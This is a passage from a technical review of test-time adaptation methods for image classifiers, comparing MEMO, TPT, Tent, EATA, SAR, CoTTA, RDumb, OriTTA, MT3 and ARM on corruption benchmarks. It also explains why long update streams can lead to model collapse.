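| RVT*-small, ImageNet-C | 49.4 | 53.0 | 48.0 | 40.6 |
| RVT*-small, ImageNet-R | 52.3 | 49.0 | 51.1 | 43.8 |
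| RVT*-small, ImageNet-A | 73.9 | 68.9 | 74.4 | 69.8 |

On the CIFAR sets, averaging reduces error almost as much as MEMO does. Both beat rotation-based test-time training, which had errors of 21.5% on CIFAR-10-C over all five severities and 15.9% on CIFAR-10.1. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, averaging slightly increases error, while MEMO reduces it by 6.8 points, 5.3 from the normalisation statistics and 1.5 from the gradient step.

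The best evidence that the update itself helps comes from RVT*-small, a vision transformer designed to be robust. MEMO improved its ImageNet-C score by 8.8 points, compared with 1.4 for the better of the two controls. On ImageNet-A, however, averaging did slightly better than MEMO.

Better source models gained less from MEMO in some cases and more in others. A ResNet-50 trained with heavy image alterations, which started at 53.6 on ImageNet-C, gained only 3.8 points. But ResNeXt-101, a larger network, gained more after better pre-training. When it was trained on ImageNet alone, MEMO cut its error on ImageNet-A from 90.0% to 84.3%, and averaging cut it to 83.2%. When it was first trained on billions of Instagram images, MEMO cut its error from 54.9% to 43.2%, while averaging cut it only to 49.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggested that MEMO might combine well with large-scale pre-training, but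 later tests on vision-language models were less encouraging.

### Vision-language models

CLIP, released in 2021, was trained on pairs of images and captions. One encoder turns an image into a vector and another does the same for text. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the closest, so it can handle new classes without further training.

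Test-time prompt tuning (TPT; Shu et al., 2022) applies MEMO's idea to vision-language models such as CLIP. It makes altered copies of the image, keeps those with the most confident predictions, and minimises the entropy of their average prediction. The update changes only a few vectors in the prompt (the words around the class name) and leaves the image and text encoders frozen. TPT discards the changes before the next image.

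Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *USE*, explain what this update learns from. Write p̄ for the average prediction over the selected copies. The gradient of its entropy is −Σ_c (ln p̄_c + 1)∇p̄_c. The probabilities always add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero and the "+ 1" drops out. What remains is the gradient of

−Σ_c p̄_c ln q_c,

where q is a copy of p̄ held constant. TPT therefore trains the model towards its own average prediction, as though that were a label. If the average favours the wrong class, the update strengthens the mistake.

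Averaging without updating the model uses the same information, so it is again the natural control. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) each reran many methods in one codebase. ZERO, which both studies include, keeps the model frozen and chooses the class by a vote over the copies on which the model is confident. The natural variants in the table are four versions of ImageNet: newly collected photographs, sketches, artistic renditions and the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. The fine-grained sets test distinctions such as car model or flower species.

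| Model | Test sets | Fixed | TPT | ZERO, no update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | Natural variants of ImageNet | 57.20% | 59.91% | 60.93% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-C | 25.51% | 25.55% | 22.95% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | Ten fine-grained sets | 55.84% | 57.80% | 55.76% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | Natural variants of ImageNet | 67.34% | 68.23% | 72.44% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | Ten fine-grained sets | 73.89% | 74.12% | 71.41% |

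The first two rows come from Huang and colleagues and the others from Sheng and colleagues. SigLIP resembles CLIP but uses a different training loss and is considerably more accurate. On the natural variants, TPT gained 2.7 points with CLIP's ViT-B/16 and 0.9 with SigLIP. Voting gained more than TPT with both models, by a large margin with SigLIP. On the fine-grained sets, voting reduced accuracy, and TPT gained two points with CLIP's ResNet-50 but only 0.2 with SigLIP.

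TPT did not improve CLIP on ImageNet-C, the benchmark where earlier per-image methods had their clearest successes. This is probably because TPT changes only the text side of the model, while noise and blur shift the image features. BATCLIP, which adapts normalisation or encoder parameters, reached 30.91% in the same comparison, the highest of more than 20 methods. However, it learns from batches, so its result is little evidence of how much adapting to a single image could help.

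Test-time updates help less when the model has already been trained for its task. Sheng and colleagues applied TPT to versions of CLIP that other methods had already tuned on labelled ImageNet examples. Average accuracy on the fine-grained datasets rose by 0.9 points with CoOp and 0.7 with MaPLe. With TeCoA, which trains the image encoder to resist manipulated images, it fell from 36.23% to 35.96%. Excluding the reward-based RLCF, which relies on the original CLIP, only one of six per-image methods improved on the fixed TeCoA model, by 0.29 points.

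Updates also distort a model's confidence. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so a model that is 90% confident and right 70% of the time has a gap of 20 points. Across ImageNet and its four natural variants, Sheng and colleagues found that TPT raised CLIP's calibration error from 6.1% to 16.4%. A loss that rewards confident predictions whether or not they are correct is likely to have this effect. Poor calibration matters wherever someone uses the model's confidence to decide when to ask a person.

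Huang and colleagues varied the parts of TPT separately to find the source of its gains. In one test, going from one gradient step to 20 raised accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% but took about 15 times as long. Making more copies of the image while keeping a single step added almost as much (3.8 points). Discarding the copies on which the model was unconfident added about 3.0 points. They conclude that the number and quality of the copies matter more than taking many gradient steps.

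Jiang and colleagues give the original image more weight. They found that the model's prediction for it is sometimes better than the average over the altered copies, especially on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, while the average does better on SUN397, a set of scenes. Their method mixes the two predictions, giving the original a weight between 0.3 and 0.7 that grows with the share of copies on which the model is less confident than on the original. If that share is 80%, the weight is 0.62. The mixture can be the training target for a prompt update or the final answer without an update, and Jiang and colleagues report that each version outperforms comparable methods.

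For vision-language models, a single image still offers some gain on natural shifts, but a frozen model can often gain as much or more by voting. This conclusion is specific to prompt tuning. The comparisons do not include masked reconstruction on CLIP or SigLIP, and the large gain in TTT-MAE and MEMO's gains on RVT*-small both came from changing the image network.

### How much one image can reveal

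Gandelsman and colleagues offer a small theoretical model of what a single input can contribute. Suppose the correct output depends only on the main direction in which the training inputs vary, y = w(u₁ · x), and that a corruption then rotates every input by the same unknown amount. The fixed model keeps using u₁, which is now the wrong direction. Test-time training instead takes the main direction of the mixture

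(1 − α)Σ + α x̃x̃ᵀ,

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs and x̃ is the corrupted test input. With α = 0 this is the fixed model. With α = 1 the estimated direction is that of x̃ itself, so the prediction becomes w‖x̃‖ and depends only on the input's length. Gandelsman and colleagues prove that some value between the two has a lower expected error than the fixed model, provided the corruption turns the main direction by less than 90 degrees. One input can therefore improve on what the training data provide but cannot replace them. The theorem does not give the best α, which depends on the unknown corruption.

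A single image is also a poor guide to how a corruption generally affects a network, as Hwang and colleagues argue in their work on OriTTA. OriTTA processes one image at a time but keeps its updates. Some of their results are labelled "episodic", but the model does not return to its source state after each image, so those results are not directly comparable with the ones above.

Episodic experiments reset the model after each input, so they cannot show whether an update is safe to keep or what the model could gain from earlier images. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the online version, which keeps its updates, gained far more than the episodic version on most corruptions.

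Accuracy figures also leave out computing time. TTT-MAE processes 2,560 masked copies of every image it classifies. The MEMO paper reports 0.97 seconds per image with 64 copies, compared with 0.025 seconds for re-estimating normalisation statistics alone. Creating the altered copies took most of that time, and using only four reduced the total to 0.10 seconds. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) stopped its MEMO run after 623,000 of a benchmark's 7.5 million images and estimated that the full run would take 972 hours on one graphics card.

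## Experiments that keep updates across a stream of inputs

Keeping updates from one input to the next can give much larger gains than discarding them. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, Sun and colleagues raised their jointly trained network's accuracy from 66.7% to 69.0% by taking ten gradient steps on rotation prediction for each image and restoring the source model afterwards. When they took one step per image and kept the updates, accuracy averaged 79.6% over the stream.

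A small calculation suggests why. Suppose each image in a foggy stream moves a parameter by 0.01 in the direction that corrects for fog, plus a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.05, that depends on the picture. After one image, the random part is typically several times larger than the useful part. After 2,500 images, the useful parts add up to 25, while the random parts mostly cancel and leave about 2.5. Errors that always point the same way also add up. If each update also moves the parameter by 0.002 towards predicting one favoured class, that error reaches 5 after 2,500 images, and it can keep growing after the model has fully corrected for the fog.

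### Online test-time training and Tent

On ImageNet-C, the accuracy of online test-time training rose a great deal over the first 10,000 images and was still rising near the end of the 50,000. On many corruption types, its final accuracy was more than three times that of the fixed models. On ordinary ImageNet images, it lost 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

Sun and colleagues also compared the online method with a form of domain adaptation that had the whole unlabelled test set during training. Online test-time training had less information at every point, but its error was lower on average (20.4% compared with 22.6%) and on 13 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, all except impulse noise and contrast. Their explanation is that domain adaptation needs features that suit both source and target images, whereas the online method can forget the source, which did no harm in their setting.

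That setting was favourable because Sun and colleagues shuffled the test images and ran each corruption as a separate stream. In one experiment they instead made the noise grow steadily stronger through the stream, and the online method still beat both the fixed model and the episodic version. On the seven video classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, where each frame comes from a different clip, keeping the updates raised average accuracy only from 45.2% to 45.4%.

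Tent had an error of 44.0% on ImageNet-C in one pass over the stream, keeping its updates to the normalisation layers as it went. When Wang and colleagues adapted it on all the images before classifying them, the error fell to 42.3%. The best robust-training method in their comparison, which trains on deliberately chosen noise, had an error of 50.2%, or 47.4% when stylised images were added to its training.

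On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, most of Tent's improvement came from re-estimating the normalisation statistics, which carries nothing over. When a classifier trained on photographs of house numbers had to read handwritten digits, most of it came from the accumulated updates:

| Test set | Fixed model | Re-estimated normalisation | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
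| House numbers to handwritten digits | 18.2% | 15.7% | 10.0% |

The figures are error rates, measured after the models had adapted in a pass over the whole set of images. Tent lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C by 26.5 points, of which 23.5 came from re-estimating the normalisation statistics. Like Sun and colleagues, Wang and colleagues shuffled the images and returned to the source model before each new corruption.

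### Streams that remove the gain

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, examined what happens when the stream is less orderly. They tested Tent and rotation-based test-time training on mixtures of corruptions, on small batches, and on streams in which the mix of classes changes over time. Batch normalisation suffers in all these conditions, because its statistics come from whatever images happen to be in the batch:

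- In a mixed batch, the average may describe none of the images. If half the images have a channel mean of 2 and half have −2, the batch mean is 0, and re-estimation corrects neither half.
- In a very small batch, the mean and variance are noisy estimates.
- In a batch consisting mostly of dogs, the statistics describe dogs as well as the weather, and normalising removes some of the signal that identifies the class.

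Outside benchmarks, consecutive inputs are often similar, as when frames from a car's camera show much the same objects. Niu and colleagues found that networks with group or layer normalisation, which use no batch statistics, were more stable under Tent and test-time training but could still fail. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), an extension of their work, reports results for plain entropy minimisation in one of the harder settings. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation reached 70.5% accuracy on images with changed brightness but 1.8% on fog, and a vision transformer reached 76.1% on brightness but 1.4% on shot noise.

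Some methods still improve accuracy when each batch contains a single image. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) reports 43.5% accuracy on ImageNet-R with single images and 43.6% with batches of 64, both small gains over the fixed model's 41.8%.

Updating a model over a long stream can lower its accuracy even when the images arrive shuffled and in large batches. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, first used the standard test, in which the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C follow one another at the highest severity, 750,000 images in total, and the model is never reset to the source model. Over this stream, a ResNet-50 averaged 15.6% accuracy with Tent, 18.0% with no updates and 31.5% with re-estimated normalisation statistics.

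Press and colleagues considered even this stream too short and too uneven to show how a method performs in the long run, so they built a longer one, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each run has 7.5 million images, and every image has two corruptions, one growing milder over the stream as the other grows stronger. To keep the difficulty constant, they measured the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 on more than 463 million corrupted images, then chose sequences of corruptions that keep it near 34% (Easy), 17% (Medium) or 2% (Hard). Tent's accuracy averaged 3.9% on the Easy streams and 1.4% on the Medium ones.

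### How collapse happens

Press and colleagues say that a model has collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted model. This usually happens because the model comes to predict the same few classes for every input.

The earlier example of three images that share one adjustable shift b shows the mechanism. Their logits for class A were 1.5, 1.0 and −0.2, and one entropy step of size 5 set b to 0.62, which changed the third prediction from B to A. Suppose the model keeps this update and similar batches keep arriving. The last column tracks a different image, not used in the updates, that the source model assigns to B with 95% confidence.

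| Step | Size of the gradient | Shift b after the step | Third image: probability of A | Confident B image: probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 1.50 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 2.38 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 3.02 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 3.46 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

The first step may well have been right, but by the fifth the model assigns even a clear example of B to A. The gradient first grows, because the third image now pushes b in the same direction as the other two, and then shrinks, because all three predictions are nearly certain and little entropy is left. By then the loss is low, accuracy on B is close to zero, and nothing in the update rule would lower b again.

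Niu and colleagues recorded the same sequence in a real network when they ran Tent on a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, using images with Gaussian noise. At severity 3 the size of the gradient stayed steady and the model worked well. At severity 5 it suddenly rose and then fell almost to zero, while the model began predicting a single class for every image. If the stream then moves to another corruption, adaptation starts from this damaged model.

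A batch that also contained confident examples of B would have pulled b the other way, so collapse comes sooner when the stream is sorted by class than when it is shuffled and balanced. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022) similarly notes that entropy minimisation can silently damage a model when batches contain few classes, and that repeated updates on a narrow part of the target data make the model over-specialised. Its method avoids this danger by adjusting only the model's outputs for the current batch and leaving the parameters unchanged.

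### Filters, anchors, averages and resets

Most repairs keep the accumulated updates and try to limit the damage they do. Press and colleagues ran several of them on the same ResNet-50. The figures are average accuracies:

| Method | Safeguard | 750,000 images | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | No updates | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Re-estimated normalisation | Nothing carried over | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
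| Tent | None | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | Averaged teacher, random restoration of weights | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | Filters out some images | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | Same filters, plus a penalty for moving the weights | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | Same filters, plus a full reset every 1,000 batches | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

EATA (2022) builds on Tent but learns from fewer images. It skips an image if the entropy of its prediction exceeds a threshold of 40% of the maximum (2.76 for 1,000 classes). It also skips an image if its predicted probabilities closely resemble the average of earlier predictions, because such an image adds little new information and would reinforce classes the model already predicts often. The remaining images get a weight of exp(2.76 − H), where H is the entropy of the prediction, so a prediction with an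 entropy of 0.76 counts 7.4 times as much as one at the threshold.

The second part of EATA is a penalty on moving away from the source parameters θ⁰, of the form

Σ_i ω_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²,

where ω_i is an estimate of how important parameter i was to the source model. EATA calculates these importances from a sample of source data, using the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to each parameter. A parameter the source model hardly depends on can move freely, and an important one stays close to where it was.

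ETA is EATA without the penalty, so comparing their rows in the table separates the effect of the penalty from that of the filters. Over 750,000 images, ETA did better by two points because it could adapt further. On the longer CCC-Medium test, ETA ended at 1.1% accuracy and EATA at 35.4%. The filters alone slowed ETA's collapse enough that the shorter test didn't show it.

Even with the penalty, EATA can do worse than the fixed model. When Press and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, EATA beat the fixed model over 750,000 images (44.4% vs. 40.1%) but lost to it on CCC-Medium (38.5% vs. 42.0%).

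Niu and colleagues designed SAR after seeing that large gradients come just before collapse. Filtering by gradient size would be the obvious remedy, but the typical size differs between models and corruptions, and no single threshold fits. Entropy always lies between zero and the logarithm of the number of classes, so SAR filters on that instead. Some images with low entropy still produce large gradients. SAR makes the model less sensitive to them by looking for parameters where the entropy stays low even after a small disturbance:

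1. Compute the entropy gradient g at the current parameters θ.
2. Move a fixed distance ρ in the direction that raises entropy fastest, to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient there, and apply it to the original θ.

Each update takes two gradient computations. SAR also tracks a moving average of the entropy and restores the source model when that average becomes very small, because a collapsed model makes extremely confident predictions.

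The ablations in *Adapt in the Wild* show that stable adaptation needs both the filter and the disturbance step in nearly all the hard settings. The exceptions are a vision transformer on snow and frost with imbalanced classes, and on frost with single images. Hwang and colleagues later tested a vision transformer on ImageNet-C with one image at a time, resetting to the source model before each corruption. SAR averaged 57.8% accuracy and Tent 51.0%. When they sorted the images by class, a kind of disorder SAR was designed to handle, SAR averaged 44.6% and Tent 51.1%.

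CoTTA, also from 2022, keeps two copies of the model. A student learns by gradient steps to match the predictions of a teacher, and the teacher's parameters are a slow average of the student's:

θ_teacher ← 0.999 θ_teacher + 0.001 θ_student

An error in one student update therefore barely affects the teacher. When the source model is unsure about an image, CoTTA also averages the teacher's predictions over several altered copies of it. After every step it resets a random 0.1% of the student's weights to their source values, so each weight is reset about once every 1,000 steps on average.

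Averaging removes random errors, but if the student drifts steadily in one direction, the teacher follows with a delay. This may be why CoTTA reached 34.0% on the shorter stream but fell below the fixed model on all three versions of CCC. Press and colleagues observed that CoTTA's accuracy was already declining on the shorter stream, with no sign of where the decline would stop.

RDumb, the paper's own baseline, uses ETA's loss and filters unchanged but restores the full source model after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. These resets raised accuracy on CCC-Medium from ETA's 1.1% to 38.9%, and RDumb did better than EATA in every column of the table. Across nine network architectures on CCC-Medium, it beat EATA on seven and lost on the other two by 0.4 and 0.1 points. This implies that the more elaborate safeguards available in 2023 retained little useful knowledge over long periods, since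 regularly discarding everything the model had learned did not lower accuracy on average.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* studies the same long-run decline on corruptions, artistic renditions and other non-synthetic shifts, and shows that accuracy falls sharply after each of RDumb's resets. A user of a safety system may care more about those drops than about average accuracy. The paper also argues that a single reset interval is unlikely to suit every stream, and reports comparable accuracy from its own method, which has no reset interval. Press and colleagues chose RDumb's interval of 1,000 batches by testing on corruptions that are not in the benchmark.

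### Settings, source models and kinds of shift

Many of these comparisons come from the developers of one of the methods. As an independent check, *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2023) re-evaluated ten methods in a common benchmark, TTAB, under online and episodic protocols. The tests covered corruptions, natural shifts, changes in class frequencies and misleading correlations in the training data.

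They found hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the number of steps, very hard to choose. A user has no test labels to compare settings with, and in an online stream the model's state at each batch depends on all earlier batches, so a setting that works for a while may fail later. In the two-class example above, a step of size 5 is harmless for one batch but ruinous after five. ETA's results show the same problem on a larger scale, since anyone choosing between ETA and EATA on the 750,000-image stream would have picked ETA.

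*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reported that final accuracy depends crucially on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, for every model and method tested, and that well-tuned simple methods could match sophisticated ones. It recommended tuning on ImageNet-C's extra corruptions, which are set aside for that purpose, and keeping the same settings for other datasets. This helps only to the extent that the held-out corruptions resemble the shift the model encounters in use.

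Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, chose settings using stand-in measures that need no test labels. These measures worked reasonably well in most scenarios, but the only strategies that worked consistently used some supervision, either a small number of labelled test images or the original training data. The only method robust to the choice of settings restored the source model at every step, so it kept no updates from one step to the next. A published online result obtained with the best settings is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a user without labels should expect.

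Zhao and colleagues also found that the benefit varies greatly with the source model. In the RDumb study, for example, RDumb raised the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 on CCC-Medium by 21.6 points, from 17.3% to 38.9%. A base-size vision transformer gained 8.2 points, from 42.0%, and two other transformers gained 4.8 and 3.3 points. The network that gained 3.3 points started at only 33.2%, so a low starting accuracy does not by itself predict a large benefit. The best choice of parameters to update also depends on the model. In the 2021 study, updating only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers worked best for convolutional networks, while updating all parameters worked best for vision transformers.

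Even with the best settings for each method, Zhao and colleagues found none that could handle all the common types of shift. Part of the reason is that entropy methods correct a change in appearance that affects many images alike. A change in class frequencies needs a different correction, and a model that relies on a misleading background will become more confident in the predictions it bases on that background. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023), which appeared at about the same time, made a broader comparison of 13 methods on five datasets, including methods that adapt to the whole target set before predicting, which TTAB leaves out.

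### Single-image streams in 2026

Hwang and colleagues published the most demanding recent comparison in October 2026, in the paper that introduced OriTTA. They fed the models one image at a time, with one update per image, through all 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C. In half of the runs the images came in random order, and in the other half each class arrived as one long block. They also ran each stream with and without a return to the source model between corruptions. The table gives average accuracies for a ResNet-50 with group normalisation:

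| Method | Reset between corruptions, shuffled | Reset between corruptions, sorted by class | No reset, shuffled | No reset, sorted by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 24.1% | 24.9% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| EATA | 38.2% | 30.8% | 27.3% | 7.6% |
| SAR | 35.9% | 35.9% | 12.7% | 21.6% |
| DeYO | 42.9% | 43.2% | 12.5% | 12.4% |
| ReCAP | 46.9% | 46.3% | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| OriTTA | 49.6% | 49.0% | 40.8% | about 42% |

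DeYO and ReCAP are newer methods that choose more carefully which images to learn from. They clearly beat EATA and SAR when the model was reset to its source state before each corruption. Without the resets, DeYO and ReCAP lost this advantage and had collapsed by the fourth or fifth corruption in the sequence. Of the older methods, EATA kept the most accuracy on the shuffled stream, but it lost most of that accuracy when the images were sorted by class, possibly because its filter compares each prediction with the average of earlier ones. That comparison is not very informative when the average reflects a single class.

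Averages over a few runs can hide the risk of failure. Hwang and colleagues repeated the fog experiment 100 times with different random orders, starting from the source model each time, and counted the runs that ended below 5% accuracy. Tent had 100 such runs, DeYO 66, the recent method SaTeen 62, and ReCAP 33. EATA, SAR and OriTTA had none. ReCAP's accuracy averaged 39.2% over the 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 25.4 points, because some runs succeeded and others failed completely. A user gets only one run and, without labels, can't directly tell whether it has failed.

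To check for this, OriTTA reclassifies its stored images, one per predicted class, at intervals and restores the source model if more than a quarter of them are assigned to the same class. A long run of dog images does not trigger the check because it depends only on the stored images. SAR's entropy check lacks this protection, since a model's confidence may be justified, and RDumb resets the model whether or not anything has gone wrong.

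The results again depend heavily on the source model. With a vision transformer, the newer methods did not collapse. Without resets on a shuffled stream, SaTeen averaged 61.6%, ReCAP 61.4% and OriTTA 62.9%. OriTTA's 1.3-point lead is far smaller than its lead on the ResNet-50, so much of its advantage comes from not collapsing on a network where the other methods do. The difference was larger on CIFAR-100-C with a network that uses batch normalisation, where OriTTA scored 58.8% and the next best method, EATA, scored 29.2%. All the competing methods ran with the settings their developers had published for single images. Hwang and colleagues used one group of settings for OriTTA throughout, but they chose those settings themselves, and nobody else has yet tested them on a stream as long as CCC.

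*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and compiles published results. On the standard CIFAR-10-C sequence, which runs through 15 corruptions with 10,000 images each and never resets the model, it gives error rates of 43.5% for the fixed model, 20.4% for re-estimated normalisation, 20.7% for Tent, 20.3% for SAR, 17.8% for EATA and 16.2% for CoTTA. The best result with a convolutional network is 13.9%, from RMT, which adds a memory of test images to a teacher and student. After one pass, Tent's accumulated updates have made it slightly worse than re-estimating normalisation alone. After ten passes, its error can exceed 50%, which is worse than not adapting.

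In their survey, Maharana and colleagues recommend teacher–student methods as the default where memory permits, since two copies of the network need about twice the space, and they describe CoTTA as stable over repeated rounds. The results on CCC suggest the opposite for CoTTA. The length of the stream probably explains much of the disagreement. The survey's standard protocol for ImageNet-C uses 5,000 images per corruption, or 75,000 in all, and the survey reports accuracies on it of 37.5% for Tent, 43.8% for CoTTA and 41.2% for EATA. On the 750,000 images that Press and colleagues used, the figures were 15.6%, 34.0% and 41.8%. The survey takes its numbers from several sources, so other settings may differ too, but the pattern fits an effect of stream length, since EATA, which did not collapse with this network, scored almost the same on both lengths.

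The survey warns against reading too much into these rankings. Part of the success of teacher–student methods on CIFAR-10-C comes from the protocol's large, shuffled batches of 200 images. The corruptions also come in a fixed order and last equally long, and methods can exploit this regularity without their developers intending it. Newer protocols vary the length of each condition, let earlier conditions return, or draw most of a batch from a few classes. Only some methods have been tested on streams where conditions change at irregular intervals, and they generally do worse there than on the standard sequence.

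## Direct comparisons with meta-learned initialisations

A fair test of a meta-learned initialisation compares ordinary training with meta-training, each with and without the test-time update, using the same network and training images. Few studies report all four combinations. Studies also differ in whether the update uses labels, and results with labels are weak evidence about adaptation without them.

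### MT3: one unlabelled image and one step

Bartler and colleagues ran all four conditions for MT3, their version of the hybrid with an unlabelled inner loop and a labelled outer loop. They used a 26-layer network with group normalisation, much like the one Sun and colleagues used, but replaced rotation prediction with a variant of BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent). This self-supervised method makes two altered copies of an image by cropping, flipping and recolouring it, and trains the network to predict its representation of one copy from the other. For a prediction r and a target z, the loss is

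2 − 2(r · z)/(‖r‖ ‖z‖),

which is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 4 when they point in opposite directions. BYOL does not need other images for contrast, so it can run on a single test image.

Each round of meta-training has three parts:

1. Take four batches of eight training images. Give each batch its own random distortion, a mixture of flipping, slight blur, a brightness change and weak Gaussian noise, so that each batch simulates a small shift.
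2. For each batch, take one gradient step of size 0.1 on the BYOL loss. The unadapted model supplies the targets.
3. Classify the eight images with the adapted parameters, and change the starting parameters to lower the classification loss plus a tenth of the BYOL loss.

At test time, MT3 makes 32 pairs of altered copies of one image, takes one step, classifies the image and restores the starting parameters. The control is joint training with the same architecture and the same alterations, but no inner step. The table gives average accuracies at severity 5 over three training runs:

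| Test set | Plain classifier | Joint training, fixed | Joint training, one step | Meta-training, fixed | Meta-training, one step (MT3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 64.3% | 74.0% | 73.5% | 71.4% | 75.6% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 32.8% | 39.4% | 39.1% | 39.3% | 40.3% |

On CIFAR-10-C, the test-time update lowered the jointly trained model's accuracy by 0.5 points and raised the meta-trained model's by 4.2. The gradient-alignment argument would predict this if joint training left the gradients of the two losses poorly aligned and meta-training aligned them. The jointly trained model lost the most accuracy on pixelated images, where one step reduced it from 65.0% to 62.1%. Taking ten steps lowered its average accuracy further.

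Before any update, the meta-trained model was 2.6 points less accurate than the jointly trained one. Most of its 4.2-point gain from updating therefore only made up that deficit, and its final lead over the best fixed model was 1.6 points. A user who had no time for the update would have done better with joint training. On CIFAR-100-C the final lead was 0.9 points, and accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 points.

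The lead also depended on the type of corruption. MT3 beat the fixed, jointly trained model on eight of the 15 types, by 7.4 points on pixelation, 6.5 on motion blur and 5.6 on fog. The fixed model was ahead by one to two points on the three kinds of noise, and the two models were almost level on defocus and zoom blur. Both models had trained on noisy and blurred images, so an update probably had less left to correct.

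Bartler and colleagues updated the jointly trained control with a step size of 0.01, a tenth of MT3's, because the BYOL loss had a weight of 0.1 in joint training. With a different step size, the update might have slightly improved the control's performance instead of slightly reducing it.

Bartler and colleagues' main result is an accuracy of 75.6%, which is 6.6 points higher than the original test-time training of Sun and colleagues (69.0%). Their jointly trained model already reached 74.0% with no update, so 5.0 points of the gain come from the new auxiliary task and the stronger alterations. Meta-training and the update together account for the other 1.6. The network doesn't explain the gain, because the two studies' plain classifiers were about equally accurate, at 64.3% and 65.4%.

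Some of the alterations also resemble the benchmark's corruptions. On images with Gaussian noise, the plain classifier was 49.9% accurate and the fixed, jointly trained model was 71.7% accurate. Bartler and colleagues attribute this improvement mainly to the noise in their training data and advise caution about it.

### ARM: learning to use a batch

MT3 creates its shifts by distorting batches of ordinary images. In *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (ARM), Zhang and colleagues assume instead that the training data already come in groups, such as one group per writer or per type of corruption. Their objective is

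min over θ, φ of the average over groups of (1/K) Σ_k ℓ(g(x_k; θ′), y_k), where θ′ = h(θ, x₁, …, x_K; φ).

Here g is the classifier, x₁ to x_K are K images from one group, usually 50, and h is an adaptation procedure that sees the images without their labels. The procedure may have learnable parameters φ of its own. Zhang and colleagues tried three versions of h:

| Variant | What happens at test time | What meta-training learns |
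|---|---|---|
| ARM-CML (contextual meta-learning) | A small network turns each image into a set of numbers, and the classifier receives their average as an extra input | The small network and the classifier |
| ARM-BN (batch normalisation) | The model recomputes its normalisation statistics from the batch | Classifier weights that suit statistics from a single group |
| ARM-LL (learned loss) | One gradient step of size 0.1 on a loss that a small network computes from the classifier's outputs | The starting parameters and the loss |

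Only ARM-LL has a meta-learned initialisation in the sense of MAML. The other two meta-learn how to use the batch without a gradient step.

A batch of unlabelled inputs can help a model classify an ambiguous one. In a handwriting example, one test character could be a "2" or an "a", depending on who wrote it. The ARM model classified it as a "2" when given two unlabelled characters from the writer, but correctly as an "a" when given 50, which included both a's and 2's. A fixed model must give this character the same label for every writer, so it will be wrong for some of them.

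For the corruption tests, Zhang and colleagues trained on corrupted images, which the usual CIFAR-10-C rules do not allow. Each combination of corruption type and severity formed one group. The 56 training groups included Gaussian noise, defocus blur, snow and pixelation. The 22 test groups covered impulse noise, motion blur, fog and elastic distortion, along with harsher levels of two corruptions used in training. They used another 17 groups to choose the final model. All methods, including the unadapted classifier, used a ResNet-50 trained on the same corrupted images. The handwriting column comes from a separate experiment with a smaller network, tested on 35 writers who were not in the training data.

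| Method | CIFAR-10-C, average | CIFAR-10-C, worst group | Tiny ImageNet-C, average | Handwriting, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 69.8% | 49.6% | 41.4% | 80.1% |
| Re-estimated normalisation | 79.4% | 62.5% | 42.8% | 81.1% |
| Test-time training with rotation | 75.6% | 66.6% | 41.4% | 83.4% |
| ARM-BN | 80.9% | 71.1% | 44.9% | 85.7% |
| ARM-CML | 79.2% | 67.7% | 43.3% | 85.7% |
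| ARM-LL | 75.7% | 66.9% | 44.2% | 85.6% |
| ARM-CML without groups | 68.2% | 47.8% | 42.3% | 81.5% |
| ARM-LL without groups | 68.3% | 61.5% | 41.7% | 79.3% |

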